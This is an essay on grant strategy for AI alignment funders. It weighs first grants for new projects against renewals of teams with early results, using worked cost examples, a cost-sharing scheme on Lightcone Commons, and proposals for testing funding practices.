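Teams can face delays when every funder waits for the others to give first. *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, the announcement of an earlier grant round, calls this "donor-chicken". A team may not know for weeks or months whether it will be funded, which can affect its plans. The delays also make small experiments more expensive, because a team with a promising pilot may have to pause its work until more funding arrives.

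Lightcone Commons addresses this by having two funders who want the same project share its cost in proportion to their total budgets. If funders with $15 million and $5 million both want to complete a $1 million project, they pay $750,000 and $250,000. Neither has to commit first. Funders still have some reason to hold back, because they can see one another's plans before they commit and may rank a popular project lower in the hope that others will pay for it. The others can then change their own plans, and the round ends only when everyone agrees.

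The platform can also repay whoever funds a project first. Funders can give trusted people, called direct grantors, a budget for immediate grants. If a grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to that project goes back into the grantor's budget. If one grantor had made all 20 first grants in the example and the next round backed four of those projects, the grantor would recover $800,000 of the $4 million. The round would have to award $1.2 million to each of the four projects for each to receive $1 million.

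The early grantor gets back only the cost of the grant, while a seed investor's gains on winners pay for the failures. Habryka encourages funders to make up for this by raising the budgets of grantors whose grants have a high impact. But with a round every three months, evaluators will often decide on repayment before anyone can know the result. Grantors might then learn to fund what evaluators already like.

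SFF uses matching pledges, in which a funder promises to match outside donations up to a limit, for example at 2 to 1. The pledge pays out only if others give, so it is less likely to displace their money. But it may draw that money from other good projects. Habryka plans to give such pledges no special treatment on his platform.

### The case for concentrating on early successes

The strongest reason to concentrate funding is that even an unreliable signal saves a lot of money. In the example, a signal that misses the valuable project 40 percent of the time still cuts the cost per valuable project almost in half. A team that has worked for a year has also shown its funder how it handles problems, which a new applicant cannot do.

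Concentration also looks better if few others will pay. Alignment funders' interests overlap, so a project outside them may have only one realistic source of money, which puts q close to zero. A funder who leaves such a project to other donors in effect ends it. A funder who expects the most important decisions about AI to come within a few years also has reason to prefer existing teams, because a new project needs a first grant, a year of work and a review before anyone can decide whether to complete it.

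A good first year is partly luck, and the next will probably be somewhat worse, so a funder can enlarge a grant in stages and keep testing as it spends. Suppose it gives each of the four good-looking projects $300,000, checks again, and finds that the valuable project and one other still look good. It then gives those two the remaining $700,000 each, which brings the total to $6.6 million instead of $8 million. But every extra check takes researchers' time and makes their funding less certain, and a team that never knows whether it will exist in six months may struggle to hire.

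If the funder gave each of the 16 dropped projects another $200,000 as an exit grant, the cost per valuable project in the original example would rise from $8 million to $11.2 million, still less than half the cost of completing everything. A funder that finds it hard to stop projects might need to offer such grants in order to stop at all.

### The case for new starts

Advocates of first grants expect large sums to arrive soon. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, and expects the field to have too few organisations to spend it well. The Long-Term Future Fund's departing head reports strong interest in how to use billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. If they are right, q is high and w is low, which is when first grants do best in the example. EA Funds argues that organisations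 take time to build, so the small grants that start them must come before the money arrives.

EA Funds is raising money for this kind of grant, but its forecast could be wrong. If the wave of funding it expects does not come, the new projects will look promising and then stop for lack of a second funder. In the example, first grants produce no gain when q is zero unless the funder completes some projects itself, and a fund with $1 million could not complete even one.

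First grants have other advantages that do not depend on the wave. In the American programme for small firms, they produced more patent citations per dollar than later grants, though the later grants were much larger. First grants are also the only way to find projects that later funders will want to renew. EA Funds says that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot happens, and that many large funders do not make grants that small. It also expects to find good projects that nobody had thought to ask for, because anyone can apply.

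An early backer can often let other funders pay for the growth of a team with a famous result, and save its own renewals for teams that have done well on unfashionable questions. A project that every funder ranks first may therefore be a poor use of any one funder's renewal, as long as the others do fund it.

### Practices that would test both cases

A funder can hold money back for renewals without fixing their share in advance. It would rank renewals and new proposals in a single list, as the evaluators on Lightcone Commons do, and fund from the top until the money runs out. Two years later, it could ask evaluators to compare the weakest renewals it funded with the best new proposals it refused. If they regularly preferred the refused proposals, the funder would know it had been renewing too much. A funder that sets aside half its budget for renewals can hardly learn this, because it never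 ranks the two groups against each other.

Writing the criteria in advance makes it harder to excuse a disappointing result. Applicants to the Alignment Project could read its five assessment criteria in *How to apply* before they applied. For a renewal, the funder would also write down, at the time of the first grant, which results would lead it to stop, continue or expand, and how likely it thinks others are to pay. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund gives up to £200,000 per project and, according to the Institute's *Grants* page, asks for research that would not happen without the money. Applicants have an incentive to claim this, so whether refused projects go ahead anyway is better evidence.

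Funders could estimate q from such records, but only with a fair number of cases. If a funder declined to renew 20 good-looking projects and others completed 12 of them, its estimate would be 0.6, but the true figure could be between about 0.4 and 0.8. With 60 of 100 completed, the range would narrow to 0.5–0.7. Few funders turn down that many good projects, so several would have to pool their records. The estimate would be too low if a refusal discouraged others from taking on the project.

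Reviewers who do not know who funded a project first cannot defer to that funder or defend their own earlier choice. The Alignment Project takes a step in this direction. A member of the institute's staff helps each shortlisted team improve its proposal but does not sit on the final panel, which the institute says avoids bias in the team's favour. A funder could test whether funding history influences reviewers by showing it to only half of them. If those who saw it scored projects with well-known backers higher, the history would be influencing them. In a field this small, many reviewers would recognise the team anyway, so the test would probably understate the effect.

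Records of rejected applicants would help most with decisions about first grants, and they take little effort to collect. The Alignment Project shortlisted 41 teams that it did not fund. Asking them a year later whether they went ahead with their projects, and with whose money, would show how often its first grants replace money from elsewhere. If 12 of the 41 had gone ahead with other funding, first grants in the worked example would be the better choice only when q is above about 0.59, rather than 0.5. A funder would have to get applicants' permission to follow up before making its decision, since few people will answer questions from a funder that has just rejected them.
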